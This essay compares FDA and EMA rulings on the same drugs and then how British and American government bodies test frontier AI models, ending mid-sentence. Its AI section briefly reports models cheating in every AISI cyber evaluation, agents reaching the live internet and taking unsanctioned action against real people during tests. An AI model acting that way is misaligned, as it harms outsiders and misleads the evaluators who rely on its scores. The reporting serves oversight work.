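The agencies also judge drugs long before the main trials are finished. The FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme and the EMA's Priority Medicines scheme (PRIME) give companies extra advice on drugs for serious conditions if early results look promising. In *Considering Global Development?* (2022), Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues, who work for the two agencies, used internal files to compare 151 requests that companies had made to both programmes for the same product and use.

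Both agencies granted 42 of the requests, both turned down 51, and they split on the other 58, so they agreed on 62 percent. Agreement rises to 64 percent if we include the FDA's similar programme for cell and gene therapies.

That is not much better than chance. The published figures imply that the FDA granted 50 to 59 percent of the requests and the EMA 35 to 44 percent. Two agencies granting requests at random at those rates would agree on about half. Chance also inflates agreement on final approvals, because most applications succeed. If each agency approved nine in ten applications at random, they would agree 82 percent of the time, so the joint study's 91 percent is less impressive than it sounds.

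Different data explained only seven of the 58 disagreements. Different programme rules explained another 13, ten of which involved products that the EMA considered too far along in development for PRIME. In four cases, patients in the two regions already had different treatments available. For the remaining 34, the officials could find no reason except that the agencies had interpreted the same data differently.

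The EMA was the agency that refused in 23 of the 34 disagreements, including all seven about cancer drugs. Those seven were over how much data was enough, how strong the early results were, or whether the trial had measured something that mattered to patients. Outside cancer, the EMA refused in 16 cases and the FDA in 11, a difference that could easily be chance. Hanaizi and colleagues don't find the disagreement alarming, because early data are limited and experts have to guess what they predict.

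The table compares these results with others. Its two middle rows cover 52 drugs in the study by Kühler and colleagues, for which companies had applied to both agencies within 91 days.

| Question for the agencies | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the drug qualify for Breakthrough or PRIME support? | 151 | 62% |
| Should the review be faster than usual? | 52 | 65% |
| Should the approval be an early one, with further data to come? | 52 | 94% |
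| Should the drug be approved? (first decision) | 107 | 91% |
| Should the drug be approved? (final decision) | 107 | 98% |

Part of the difference must come from selection, since companies usually drop drugs that do badly in trials, so the agencies never rule on them. But the pattern also makes sense if the agencies agree more when they have more evidence. They had to judge AMX0035 and eteplirsen mainly on one small study each, which is closer to judging a Breakthrough request than an ordinary application.

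### Same trial, different reading

Two agencies can both approve a drug and still disagree about who should take it. Lecanemab now counts as a case of agreement if only approvals are compared, but Europe excludes people with two copies of ApoE ε4 and the United States doesn't. Such differences are common. Among the 52 drugs in the study by Kühler and colleagues, the EMA changed the company's proposed use for 21, and the FDA changed it for 17 of the 46 whose proposals were public.

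*FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 cancer drugs that received their first approval anywhere through the FDA's accelerated route between 2019 and 2023. By January 2025 the EMA had authorised 28 of them, Australia's regulator 20 and Japan's 15. The remaining drugs were a mixture of refusals, unfinished reviews and drugs for which nobody had applied, so these totals don't measure disagreement.

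In 24 of its 28 approvals, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA, and it almost always used the same primary endpoint. But in 21 of those 24, it used a different data cut-off (the date after which new results no longer count), typically about six months later. It also defined the patient group differently in 16 cases, and in 11 of those the European group was broader. For these drugs, the EMA typically waited for more results but sometimes approved the drug for more people, so it was not simply the stricter agency.

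Australia's decisions matched the FDA's most closely. In five of the 18 cases that Kim and colleagues could check, the two agencies agreed on the approval route, trials, endpoint, patients and cut-off date. Australian officials can base their assessment on a review by a regulator they trust, so some of this agreement probably comes from relying on the FDA's work. Japan granted 14 of its 15 approvals through the standard route and often looked at Japanese patients separately.

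Figures from the same trial may differ between applications. RAPS's *Study sponsors often submit different clinical evidence* reports that endpoint values differed in 13 of 19 trials submitted to both agencies, and by more than 10 percent in six of them. Later cut-off dates could explain some of these differences.

*Discrepancies in the therapeutic indications granted*, a study of new cancer drugs over three years, found that neither the maturity of the data nor the type of trial explained why the FDA and EMA approved different uses. It concluded that different regulatory policies were the more likely cause. This matches the finding that most of the agencies' disagreements about early promise arose from identical data.

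### Working groups and joint advice

The FDA and the EMA share information mainly through "clusters", standing groups of specialists from both agencies who discuss a field such as cancer, rare diseases, vaccines or biostatistics. Companies don't attend. The groups may discuss a particular drug, but each agency still reaches its own verdict.

Companies can also request parallel scientific advice, which the agencies have offered since 2009. A company sends both agencies the same questions about its development plans, usually including trial design. Each agency prepares its own answer, and the two discuss their views privately before they both meet the company. They then send separate letters. Hanaizi and colleagues say the agencies often find that they agree, and that when they don't, they can help the company plan for both positions.

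Zaide Frias, who headed the EMA's evaluation of human medicines, said the high rate of agreement in the joint study resulted from greater investment in cooperation since 2003. In the study's slightly more cautious wording, the high rate "suggests" that working together has a positive impact, as quoted in *EMA FDA analysis shows high degree of alignment in marketing application decisions*, a summary by ESMO, Europe's society of cancer specialists.

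The figures don't support even that claim. They cover one three-year period, with no earlier one for comparison, and the study did not compare drugs the clusters had discussed with drugs they had not. The agencies would probably agree on most drugs anyway, because they see largely the same trials and follow the same international guidelines for running them. The authors also worked for the two agencies whose cooperation they were assessing.

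A comparison of discussed and undiscussed drugs would be hard to interpret too. Officials are more likely to bring a difficult drug to a cluster, so the discussed drugs might show more disagreement even if the discussions helped. Hanaizi and colleagues suggest studying the clusters' agendas, which would at least show which drugs they discussed.

Companies have made little use of joint advice on the drugs that might need it most. Only one of the 42 products that both agencies had singled out as promising went through parallel scientific advice. This may be a missed opportunity, because advice can change a trial that hasn't started. The CHMP warned Biogen before the aducanumab trials that 18 months might be too short, and the FDA could have said at a joint meeting whether it agreed. Sarepta could have learned early that a small rise in dystrophin might satisfy American officials but not European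 ones. Joint advice would not have settled whether that rise was enough, but the company could have planned a trial to answer the European objection.

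## What the cases share and where they differ

In all eight disputes described so far, the FDA and the EMA had nearly the same evidence, but the point of disagreement varied. The table compares the cases.

| Drug | Evidence each agency had | Point of dispute | How each side decided | Outcome | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab (Alzheimer's) | Same two phase 3 trials, both stopped for futility, plus one small study | Does clearing plaque predict benefit? | FDA: senior officials, after advisers and statisticians objected. CHMP: consensus | US approval 2021; EU application withdrawn 2022 | None; Biogen ended the confirmatory trial |
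| Lecanemab (Alzheimer's) | Same main trial; CHMP ruled a year later | Does a small benefit justify brain swelling? | FDA: early, then full approval. CHMP: refusal, then reversal | EU excludes two-copy ApoE4 carriers; US does not | Early deaths led the FDA to add a scan |
| Donanemab (Alzheimer's) | Same main trial; CHMP also had new dosing data | As for lecanemab | FDA: full approval. CHMP: refusal, then reversal, both by majority | As for lecanemab | Nothing decisive |
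| AMX0035 (ALS) | Same 137-patient trial | Is one fragile trial enough in a fatal disease? | FDA: officials, after two advisory votes. CHMP: two refusals | US approval 2022; EU refusal 2023 | Larger trial found no benefit |
| Ataluren (Duchenne) | Same two trials by 2016 | Does a good subgroup rescue a failed trial? | FDA: two refusals to file, then rejection. CHMP: reversal, then renewals | On sale in EU 2014–2025; never approved in US | Third trial missed its goal |
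| Eteplirsen (Duchenne) | Same 12-boy study | Does a trace of dystrophin predict benefit? | FDA: centre director, against reviewers and advisers. CHMP: two refusals | US approval 2016; EU refusal 2018 | Two similar drugs failed their trial |
| Bevacizumab (breast cancer) | Same three trials; FDA counted a fourth | Is slower tumour growth a benefit in itself? | FDA: hearing, then commissioner. CHMP: review of an existing approval | US withdrawal 2011; EU kept one combination, then added another | Nothing decisive |
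| Rosiglitazone (diabetes) | Same pooled analyses, heart trial and Medicare study | Can restrictions contain a doubtful harm? | FDA: officials, in line with advisers. CHMP: opinion, then Commission decision | US restriction and EU suspension, 2010 | Re-check of heart trial; FDA eased its limits |

### What caused each split

A rough way to find the cause of a split is to take each point the agencies disagreed on and ask whether they would have reached the same verdict if they had agreed on it. Some cases have more than one plausible cause, so the causes given below are judgements about which one mattered most.

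The agencies reached different verdicts on aducanumab because they disagreed about its surrogate endpoint, plaque reduction. The EMA's outside experts and most of the FDA's own review council thought the clinical trials fell short, so the verdicts would have matched if the agencies had agreed about plaque. Bevacizumab was a similar case with the positions reversed, since the EMA's CHMP valued a delay in tumour growth for its own sake and the FDA wanted more than that.

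Both agencies accept surrogate endpoints in some cases. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* identified 21 cancer uses that both agencies had approved. For 17 of them, the agencies relied on the same main trials, and none of those trials used overall survival as its primary endpoint. Willingness to accept a surrogate seems to depend on the disease and on who is judging the surrogate.

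The decision on ataluren depended on how to combine a failed trial with more promising results. *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19* (Lexchin, Graham and colleagues, 2020) includes the agencies' answers to a question about this problem. The FDA's press office replied that a negative trial does not generally undermine positive ones, though it is more worrying when there is only one positive trial. The EMA replied that the company must explain why its drug succeeded where others failed, and that the results must be particularly compelling. Judging by these answers, the FDA should be the more forgiving agency. Its neurologists were forgiving about aducanumab, but the FDA dismissed a subgroup finding for ataluren that the CHMP took seriously.

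The FDA's press office noted that about half of all trials of effective antidepressants fail. If a drug works and each trial has an even chance of showing that it does, two trials will give one success and one failure half the time. A useless drug, with a 1 in 40 chance of success in each trial, will give that result about 5 percent of the time. The mixed result is therefore about ten times as likely if the drug works. It would raise the chance that a drug works from one in ten before the trials to slightly over half.

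But if the trials were large enough to detect a working drug nine times in ten, the same record would raise the chance that the drug works to only about 29 percent. Two agencies can agree on both results and still disagree about the drug if they explain the failed trial differently.

The flu drug Relenza divided regulators in the same way. Mulinari and Davis (2017), in *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice*, compared the FDA's review with that of Sweden, which led the European assessment. Patients on the drug recovered 1.5 days sooner than those on placebo in a Southern Hemisphere trial and 2.5 days sooner in a European one. In the largest trial, of 777 North Americans, the half-day gain could have been due to chance (p = 0.228). The Swedish reviewers accepted the manufacturer's proposal to pool the results, but the FDA's reviewers refused and treated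 the North American trial as negative. European labels came to include a claim that Relenza reduces flu complications, which the American label still lacks.

Mulinari and Davis trace the difference to working methods. FDA staff reanalysed the original data, whereas the Swedish reviewers relied on the company's summaries. This was a national review in the late 1990s, and the Swedish clinical assessor declined to be interviewed, so the case is weak evidence about how the CHMP works today. It does suggest that a regulator can rely too heavily on a company's account of the evidence even if the two never meet.

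The FDA and the CHMP split over rosiglitazone because they disagreed about whether doctors could manage the harm in ordinary practice. The FDA relied on a restricted programme, while the CHMP did not trust doctors to follow the label. The same question explains the remaining split over lecanemab and donanemab, where the FDA left the decision about high-risk patients to doctors and families. The size of the benefit mattered more to the CHMP's first refusals of those two drugs than to the final outcome, since the committee later accepted gains that were still small.

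Eteplirsen is the clearest case in which the outcome depended on who decided, because one centre director overruled nearly all of her reviewers. Such overrides are uncommon. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* covers 207 votes on first approvals between 2010 and 2021. The FDA went against its advisers in 25 of them, and in 20 of those it approved a drug they had voted against. Aducanumab and eteplirsen are both among those 20.

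Personal judgement matters in Europe too. The CHMP seldom reverses a refusal, according to PharmaVoice, but it did so without a new main trial for lecanemab, donanemab, ataluren (in 2014) and one bevacizumab combination.

The effect of regulators' closeness to the company is harder to establish. Biogen's many contacts with the FDA probably shaped the neurologists' view of aducanumab, and Janet Woodcock's remarks about Sarepta's finances raise the same worry about eteplirsen. Research offers little help. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a scoping review, covers 15 studies, but ten mainly measured how quickly the agency decided and only five focused on whether it approved the drug.

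New evidence often emerged between the two decisions, but it did not cause any of the eight splits. Among the cancer drugs that Kim and colleagues studied, the EMA's data typically extended 176 days past the FDA's when the EMA used an expedited route and 586 days past when it gave a standard approval. For AMX0035, the time between decisions changed only how long patients would have to wait for the larger trial.

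That leaves AMX0035, where reviewers at both agencies saw largely the same flaws in the same trial. Their verdicts most likely differed because they were worried about different mistakes.

### The cost of each mistake

A regulator can approve a useless drug or refuse a useful one. The first mistake causes harm H, and the second loses benefit B. If the probability that the drug works is p, approval has an expected loss of (1 − p) × H and refusal has an expected loss of p × B. Approval is better when p is greater than H/(H + B).

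Suppose two agencies agree that p is 0.4. The first thinks refusing a useful drug is twice as bad as approving a useless one, so H is 1 and B is 2. Its threshold is 0.33, and it approves. The second thinks the reverse, so H is 2 and B is 1. Its threshold is 0.67, and it refuses. Neither has misread the evidence, so further argument about the trial's statistics would not settle their disagreement.

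*A decision-theoretic approach to Bayesian clinical trial design* gives the same rule in terms of odds. Approval is right when the odds that the drug works exceed H/B. The first agency needs odds of 1 to 2 and the second needs 2 to 1, so the second requires evidence four times as strong. A probability of 0.4 gives odds of 2 to 3, so persuading the stricter agency would take a new trial result that is three times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't.

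Conventional significance tests ignore H and B. The economist Charles Manski illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer treatment in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019). Patients live one year on the existing treatment and would live either four months or five years on the new one. A standard test allows a 5 percent chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment, which would shorten patients' lives by eight months, and a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, which would deprive them of four more years. By the formula, the new treatment is worth adopting if the chance that it is better exceeds one in seven.

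A regulator who put AMX0035's chance of benefit at one in three would be right to approve it only if refusing a useful drug was at least twice as bad as approving a useless one. Many people with ALS would accept that ratio. But neither agency published a probability or a ratio, so the CHMP may have refused because it was more pessimistic about the drug than the FDA, rather than more worried about a false approval.

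Several writers have argued that one agency is more cautious by nature. Mahlich, Riou and Verry (2023), in *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation*, contrast an American tradition of individual choice, which they associate with Adam Smith, with a European paternalism that they trace to Hegel. Their best evidence is that, of the 44 applications without a randomised comparison group that both agencies received between 1999 and 2014, the EMA rejected nine and the FDA one. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. They acknowledge that the link to Smith and Hegel is only a hypothesis, and their affiliations include a biomedical company.

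Accounts of the agencies' cultures can suggest that either one is stricter. Pitts and Edwards (2023), in *Regulatory Innovation*, describe an FDA that tries to speed up innovation and help American competitiveness, and an EMA that keeps to the traditional role of independent reviewer. *Differences between the European Union and United States of America*, on drugs for iron overload, traces the FDA's origins to consumer protection and the EMA's to the need to harmonise member states' laws and commercial interests. That history would suggest that the FDA is stricter.

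The FDA was the more permissive agency in six of the eight cases, and the CHMP was in the other two, ataluren and bevacizumab. The count proves little because these are well-known disputes, not a random sample. In the agencies' joint study, by contrast, the FDA was nearly always the one to refuse first. There is better support for a narrower finding by Jihye Han and Aaron Kesselheim, reported in RAPS's *Study*, that the FDA more often gives flexibility and faster review to drugs that are the first of their kind.

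### What the formula leaves out

A regulator can also wait for more evidence, an option the formula leaves out. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026), strong results justify adoption, poor results justify rejection, and results in between justify another study if it is cheap enough. The paper's "A-value" is the highest cost at which that further study is still worth doing. It rises as the evidence gets weaker or the estimate less precise. Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied it to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout of each, and found that only three justified a further study costing $500,000.

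Waiting for a trial before making a final decision can be better than either of the formula's options. For the permissive agency, with p at 0.4, H at 1 and B at 2, permanent approval has an expected loss of 0.6 and permanent refusal has one of 0.8. If a trial would settle the question in a fifth of the time that doctors would otherwise use the drug, refusing until the result arrives has an expected loss of a fifth of 0.8, or 0.16. Approving until then has an expected loss of a fifth of 0.6, or 0.12, provided the agency withdraws the drug promptly if the trial fails.

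Accelerated approval and conditional authorisation follow this logic, which depends on approval not disturbing the trial. If approval makes the trial take more than a third longer, the loss from the delay exceeds 0.16, and refusing first becomes the better choice. The cases give reason to worry. Sarepta had not begun eteplirsen's confirmatory trial after three years, Biogen abandoned aducanumab's, and nearly half the American participants left AMX0035's larger trial to take the commercial drug. Withdrawal can also be slow, as when ataluren stayed on sale for an extra 18 months.

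Epanomeritakis and Viviano leave out the benefits that people lose while they wait. They consider this reasonable when the delay is short compared with the period of use, citing typical FDA approvals as an example. It may be reasonable for osteoporosis, but not for ALS, where many patients die before a long trial can finish.

The formula also takes the drug as given, but a regulator's standard affects which drugs companies bring to it. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company that knows more about its drug than the FDA does and puts the cost of a late-stage trial at $50 million. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial, so a company that knew its drug was useless would still profit on average from running the trial if approval were worth more than $2 billion. If the agency required two successes, and the company ran the second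 trial only after passing the first, approval would have to be worth over $80 billion. Companies rarely know that a drug is useless, but they often have doubts, and a lenient standard gives them less reason to act on those doubts.

Finally, the formula sorts drugs into useful and useless, which doesn't fit lecanemab. Both agencies accepted that the drug slowed decline but differed over which patients should be allowed to take the risk, and a single probability can't represent that disagreement.

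### The case for a single verdict

Some people regard split verdicts as waste. In *What Is Past Is Prologue* (2005), Lee, then a law student, set out four arguments for common rules: they lower the cost of developing drugs, bring drugs to patients sooner, let regulators pool their expertise, and spare volunteers from duplicate trials. Lee thought the drug industry's interest in lower costs lay behind all four, and that the industry's priority was mutual recognition, under which one country approves a drug mainly because another has.

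Regulators have already harmonised much of the work that precedes a verdict. Since 1990 they have worked with drug companies on common technical standards through the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* describes this as co-regulation, in which private members help develop the rules. The agencies in these cases were already using the same trials, so a shared verdict would have spared trial volunteers little or nothing. It would have saved the cost of a second review, which is far less than the cost of the trials.

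The argument is much stronger for countries that can't carry out a full review. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), a report the FDA requested, cites an estimate that about 100 of the World Health Organization's 194 member states lack an agency that can meet basic requirements. It recommends more "reliance", in which a regulator uses another's assessment in making its own decision, and distinguishes this from "recognition", in which it adopts the other's decision. The relying regulator stays responsible in either case.

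A small regulator that relies on the FDA and the EMA still has to decide what to do when they disagree. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* found that 13 of 20 regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean recognise foreign approvals or use them to shorten their own reviews. They rely most on the EMA, the FDA and Health Canada. A country that accepted an approval from any one of the three would have repeated the mistake of approving AMX0035 in 2022. The study warns that reliance can spread drugs of unknown benefit unless the relying agency has a strong team that can respond to new evidence. *Trust Beyond Borders* questions how much independent judgement poorer countries' regulators can keep when scarce resources push them towards a few trusted agencies.

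Others would extend recognition to the FDA and the EMA themselves. *Should FDA and EMA Team up to Approve Drugs* (Gaffney, 2014) describes a proposal by Paul Howard and Yevgeniy Feyman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. A company with approval from one agency could apply for it from the other without a full second review. Their example was a meningitis vaccine that was approved in Europe but not in the United States during outbreaks at American colleges. They would start with diseases whose biology is well understood and where there is good monitoring after approval.

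That condition would probably have kept out the Alzheimer's and ALS drugs. But scientists understand the cause of Duchenne unusually well, so reciprocity could still have given American boys ataluren and European boys eteplirsen, neither of which has shown a convincing benefit in a placebo-controlled trial. This can happen because reciprocity passes on approvals but not refusals. Suppose each agency wrongly approves one useless drug in ten and wrongly refuses one useful drug in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. If either agency's approval is enough, 19 percent of useless drugs are approved and only 1 percent of useful ones are refused. Requiring both approvals reverses those figures.

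### The case for a second opinion

Each agency controls only its own market, so a mistaken approval or refusal affects only one region. Europe's refusal of AMX0035 was useful because it kept hundreds of patients in the trial that eventually showed no benefit. With rosiglitazone, the more permissive decision proved valuable. The FDA could ease its restrictions when new analyses were reassuring, while in Europe the drug was no longer on the market.

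A second review adds less when both reviewers start from the same data. For lecanemab, the FDA and the CHMP chose the same schedule of follow-up brain scans, and it began too late for several patients who died of early swelling. The reviewers' mistakes in the calculation above would therefore not be independent in practice.

The value of separate verdicts also depends on what companies do with them. A Hoover Institution essay argues that competition between Europe's two routes to approval makes them efficient. Relenza went through the national route, and the Swedish review was the less thorough one. Gaffney, by contrast, reports a fear that companies would take their applications and fees to whichever agency asked for least. Howard and Feyman thought their safeguards made such a race to the bottom unlikely.

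These cases can't settle that dispute because they include only drugs on which the agencies disagreed. If one agency approved a drug for fear of falling behind the other, the two agreed, and the drug would not appear here. The cases do show companies trying to use one agency's decision to persuade the other. PTC asked the FDA for the flexibility it had shown with eteplirsen, and when the CHMP turned against ataluren, PTC's chief executive praised the FDA's openness.

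Agencies can also reach similar decisions while each keeps its own review. Leo and colleagues found that every breast cancer decision after bevacizumab was the same or very similar at the two agencies, although the European process took more than twice as long.

Howard and Feyman's proposal would require an agency that declined to accept the other's approval to explain publicly which standard the drug had failed to meet. This requirement would be useful even without reciprocity. The agencies gave no such explanation when they disagreed about bevacizumab.

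## How government AI evaluators test the same model today

The FDA and the EMA each have to approve or refuse a drug, so the public usually finds out when they disagree. Most government bodies that test AI models measure what a model can do and publish some of the results, but leave the developer to decide whether to release it. Two of these bodies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without the public finding out.

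### Who tests, and who can stop a release

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the science and technology department, tests AI models. The government founded it in 2023, and in about two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable models of their day. It relies on developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI to cooperate voluntarily. It can publish an alarming result, but it can't stop a company from releasing the model.

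The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported that a presidential order in September 2026 replaced the term "AI" with "super intelligence", and that the centre became CAISSI. Most of its published tests carry the name CAISI.

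NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the centre's duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses foreign models. The list does not include blocking a release. The centre is also the industry's main point of contact in the government and must guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, so it is supposed to help the companies whose models it tests. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

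Other parts of the US government may be able to do more than NIST's testing centre. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), describes "Washington pulling the plug" on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, and their return in July with the government involved. If that is right, the US government has halted a model at least once, though not through any power NIST lists for the centre.

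The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the three bodies, only the AI Office has a legal route to keeping a model off the market. Unlike EU medicines law, the Act does not require developers to get approval before launch, so the Office will probably use this route mostly on models that are already out.

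### Joint tests

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share findings, staff and access. That year they jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and AISI announced the tests in November and December. Both models are now long out of date. The tests also provide little evidence about disagreement between evaluators, because the two institutes worked as one team.

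In 2025 the institutes divided the work. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (brainai-pro.pages.dev, 2025) summarises OpenAI's account of how both tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI looked for security flaws and found some, and a trial attack using them worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI tested whether users could get round the safeguards against biological misuse in both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with special configurations and roughly weekly meetings. Their findings can't conflict because the institutes tested for different things.

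A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links government testers from several countries. In a joint exercise in 2025, institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, so it did not produce national verdicts. In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions, and it met again in Seoul that July.

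The fullest joint result concerns Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone could download and run it. A week after the release, AISI and CAISI reported on its hacking ability in a joint assessment published by CAISI (2026). They used two tests:

- ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each built on a real flaw in software inside Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. It never achieved the most serious outcome, full control of the target, which the leading models reached in 20 tasks on average.
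- The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into by itself. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5.

The testers called these results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure those models' full capabilities. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

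### Two Chinese models, tested separately

AISI and CAISI have also tested the same models independently, which is closer to what the drug agencies do. Both tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each expressed its results as a lag, by finding the older American model that performed about as well.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the US frontier by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI found that the two models' hacking ability matched that of frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. But Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 465* that,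 in AISI's findings, the models did worse on The Last Ones than on short, separate tasks.

| Model | CAISI's comparison | AISI's comparison on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, about 4 months older | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind, averaged over several fields | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

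The two columns differ by nearly three months for GLM-5.2, and the choice of test probably explains most of that. When AISI ran Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones in April, it completed 16 steps on average. GLM-5.2 completed 11 in the July comparison, with the same limit on computing. A government that had only this range would have placed GLM-5.2 clearly below Opus 4.6, while CAISI's broader set of tests put them level. Both results are valid, because a model that is good at each kind of task can still score poorly on a series of linked steps if it loses its way over many hours.

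The DeepSeek figures conflict less than they seem to because the two bodies measured different things. CAISI's eight-month figure covered abilities well beyond hacking.

Such differences could easily affect policy. A rule for open-weight models within six months of the frontier would apply to GLM-5.2 based on CAISI's comparison, but not based on AISI's range.

### How the method changes the score

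Luck matters a good deal when a test is expensive and evaluators can run it only a few times. AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, succeeded in three of its ten. A newer version of the model succeeded in six, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide could still turn up about a quarter of the time. Published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same test also vary. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes in ten, while Yellow reports three.

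Suppose a model would finish the range in 40 percent of attempts over the long run. In a batch of ten attempts, it would have about a one in six chance of succeeding at most twice, and about the same chance of succeeding at least six times. Two governments could therefore test the model in the same way and report success rates of 20 percent and 60 percent.

The way evaluators summarise the attempts can also change their verdict. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. On average it made far less progress than the leading models, but like them it had shown that it could complete the task. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. If they had stopped after five attempts, they would have had an even chance of missing the one success that supported this conclusion.

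Evaluators must also choose how much computing to allow. They usually cap the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which limits how long it can keep trying. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models could solve, and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. On The Last Ones, it ran Opus 4.6 ten times with up to 100 million tokens, but only five of its 15 runs of Opus 4.5 went beyond 10 million. Opus 4.5's score at the higher cap is therefore much less certain, which matters when GLM-5.2 is compared with it.

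Evaluators also differ in whether they allow internet access during tests. In a post on outside testing of its models, OpenAI explained that AISI had deliberately left the internet on during some cyber-range tests so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Irregular, a private company that also tests OpenAI's models, had meant to keep its tests offline. In both cases, models reached the public internet in ways that OpenAI counted as security incidents. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and in October it described how it had tightened its test environment. By November it was running its hardest range with the internet off, which is safer but simulates a more limited attacker.

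Models also cheat. AISI found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 post, and the American centre has written about the same problem. An evaluator who discards runs with cheating will report a lower score than one who counts them, even if both use the same records.

No simple formula corrects for these effects, so a reader can't use a British score at one token budget to work out what the Americans would have found at another. The most reliable comparisons are those in which one team ran all the models under the same conditions, as AISI and CAISI did for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

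### AISI's comment on OpenAI's own rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts its models by danger, and the top level is "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two conditions, either of which is enough to put a model at that level in cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

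In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It later rated both that model and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical. In its document on the successor, published on 17 November, OpenAI also described the safeguards. It limited the less restricted version to approved security specialists.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in mid-November, before OpenAI launched the model (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges,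 including The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no weak route planted by its designers for models to find. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
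| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

A twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the one that made headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the range to last much longer. Twelve successes in twelve attempts mean the model's true success rate under those conditions is very probably above 70 percent, so luck is not a serious worry here, although it makes scores on The Last Ones less certain.

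AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI based this on the second condition in OpenAI's definition, a new attack from start to finish on a hardened target. AISI checked the evidence against that definition and did not apply a threshold of its own.

The institute also listed what the test left out:

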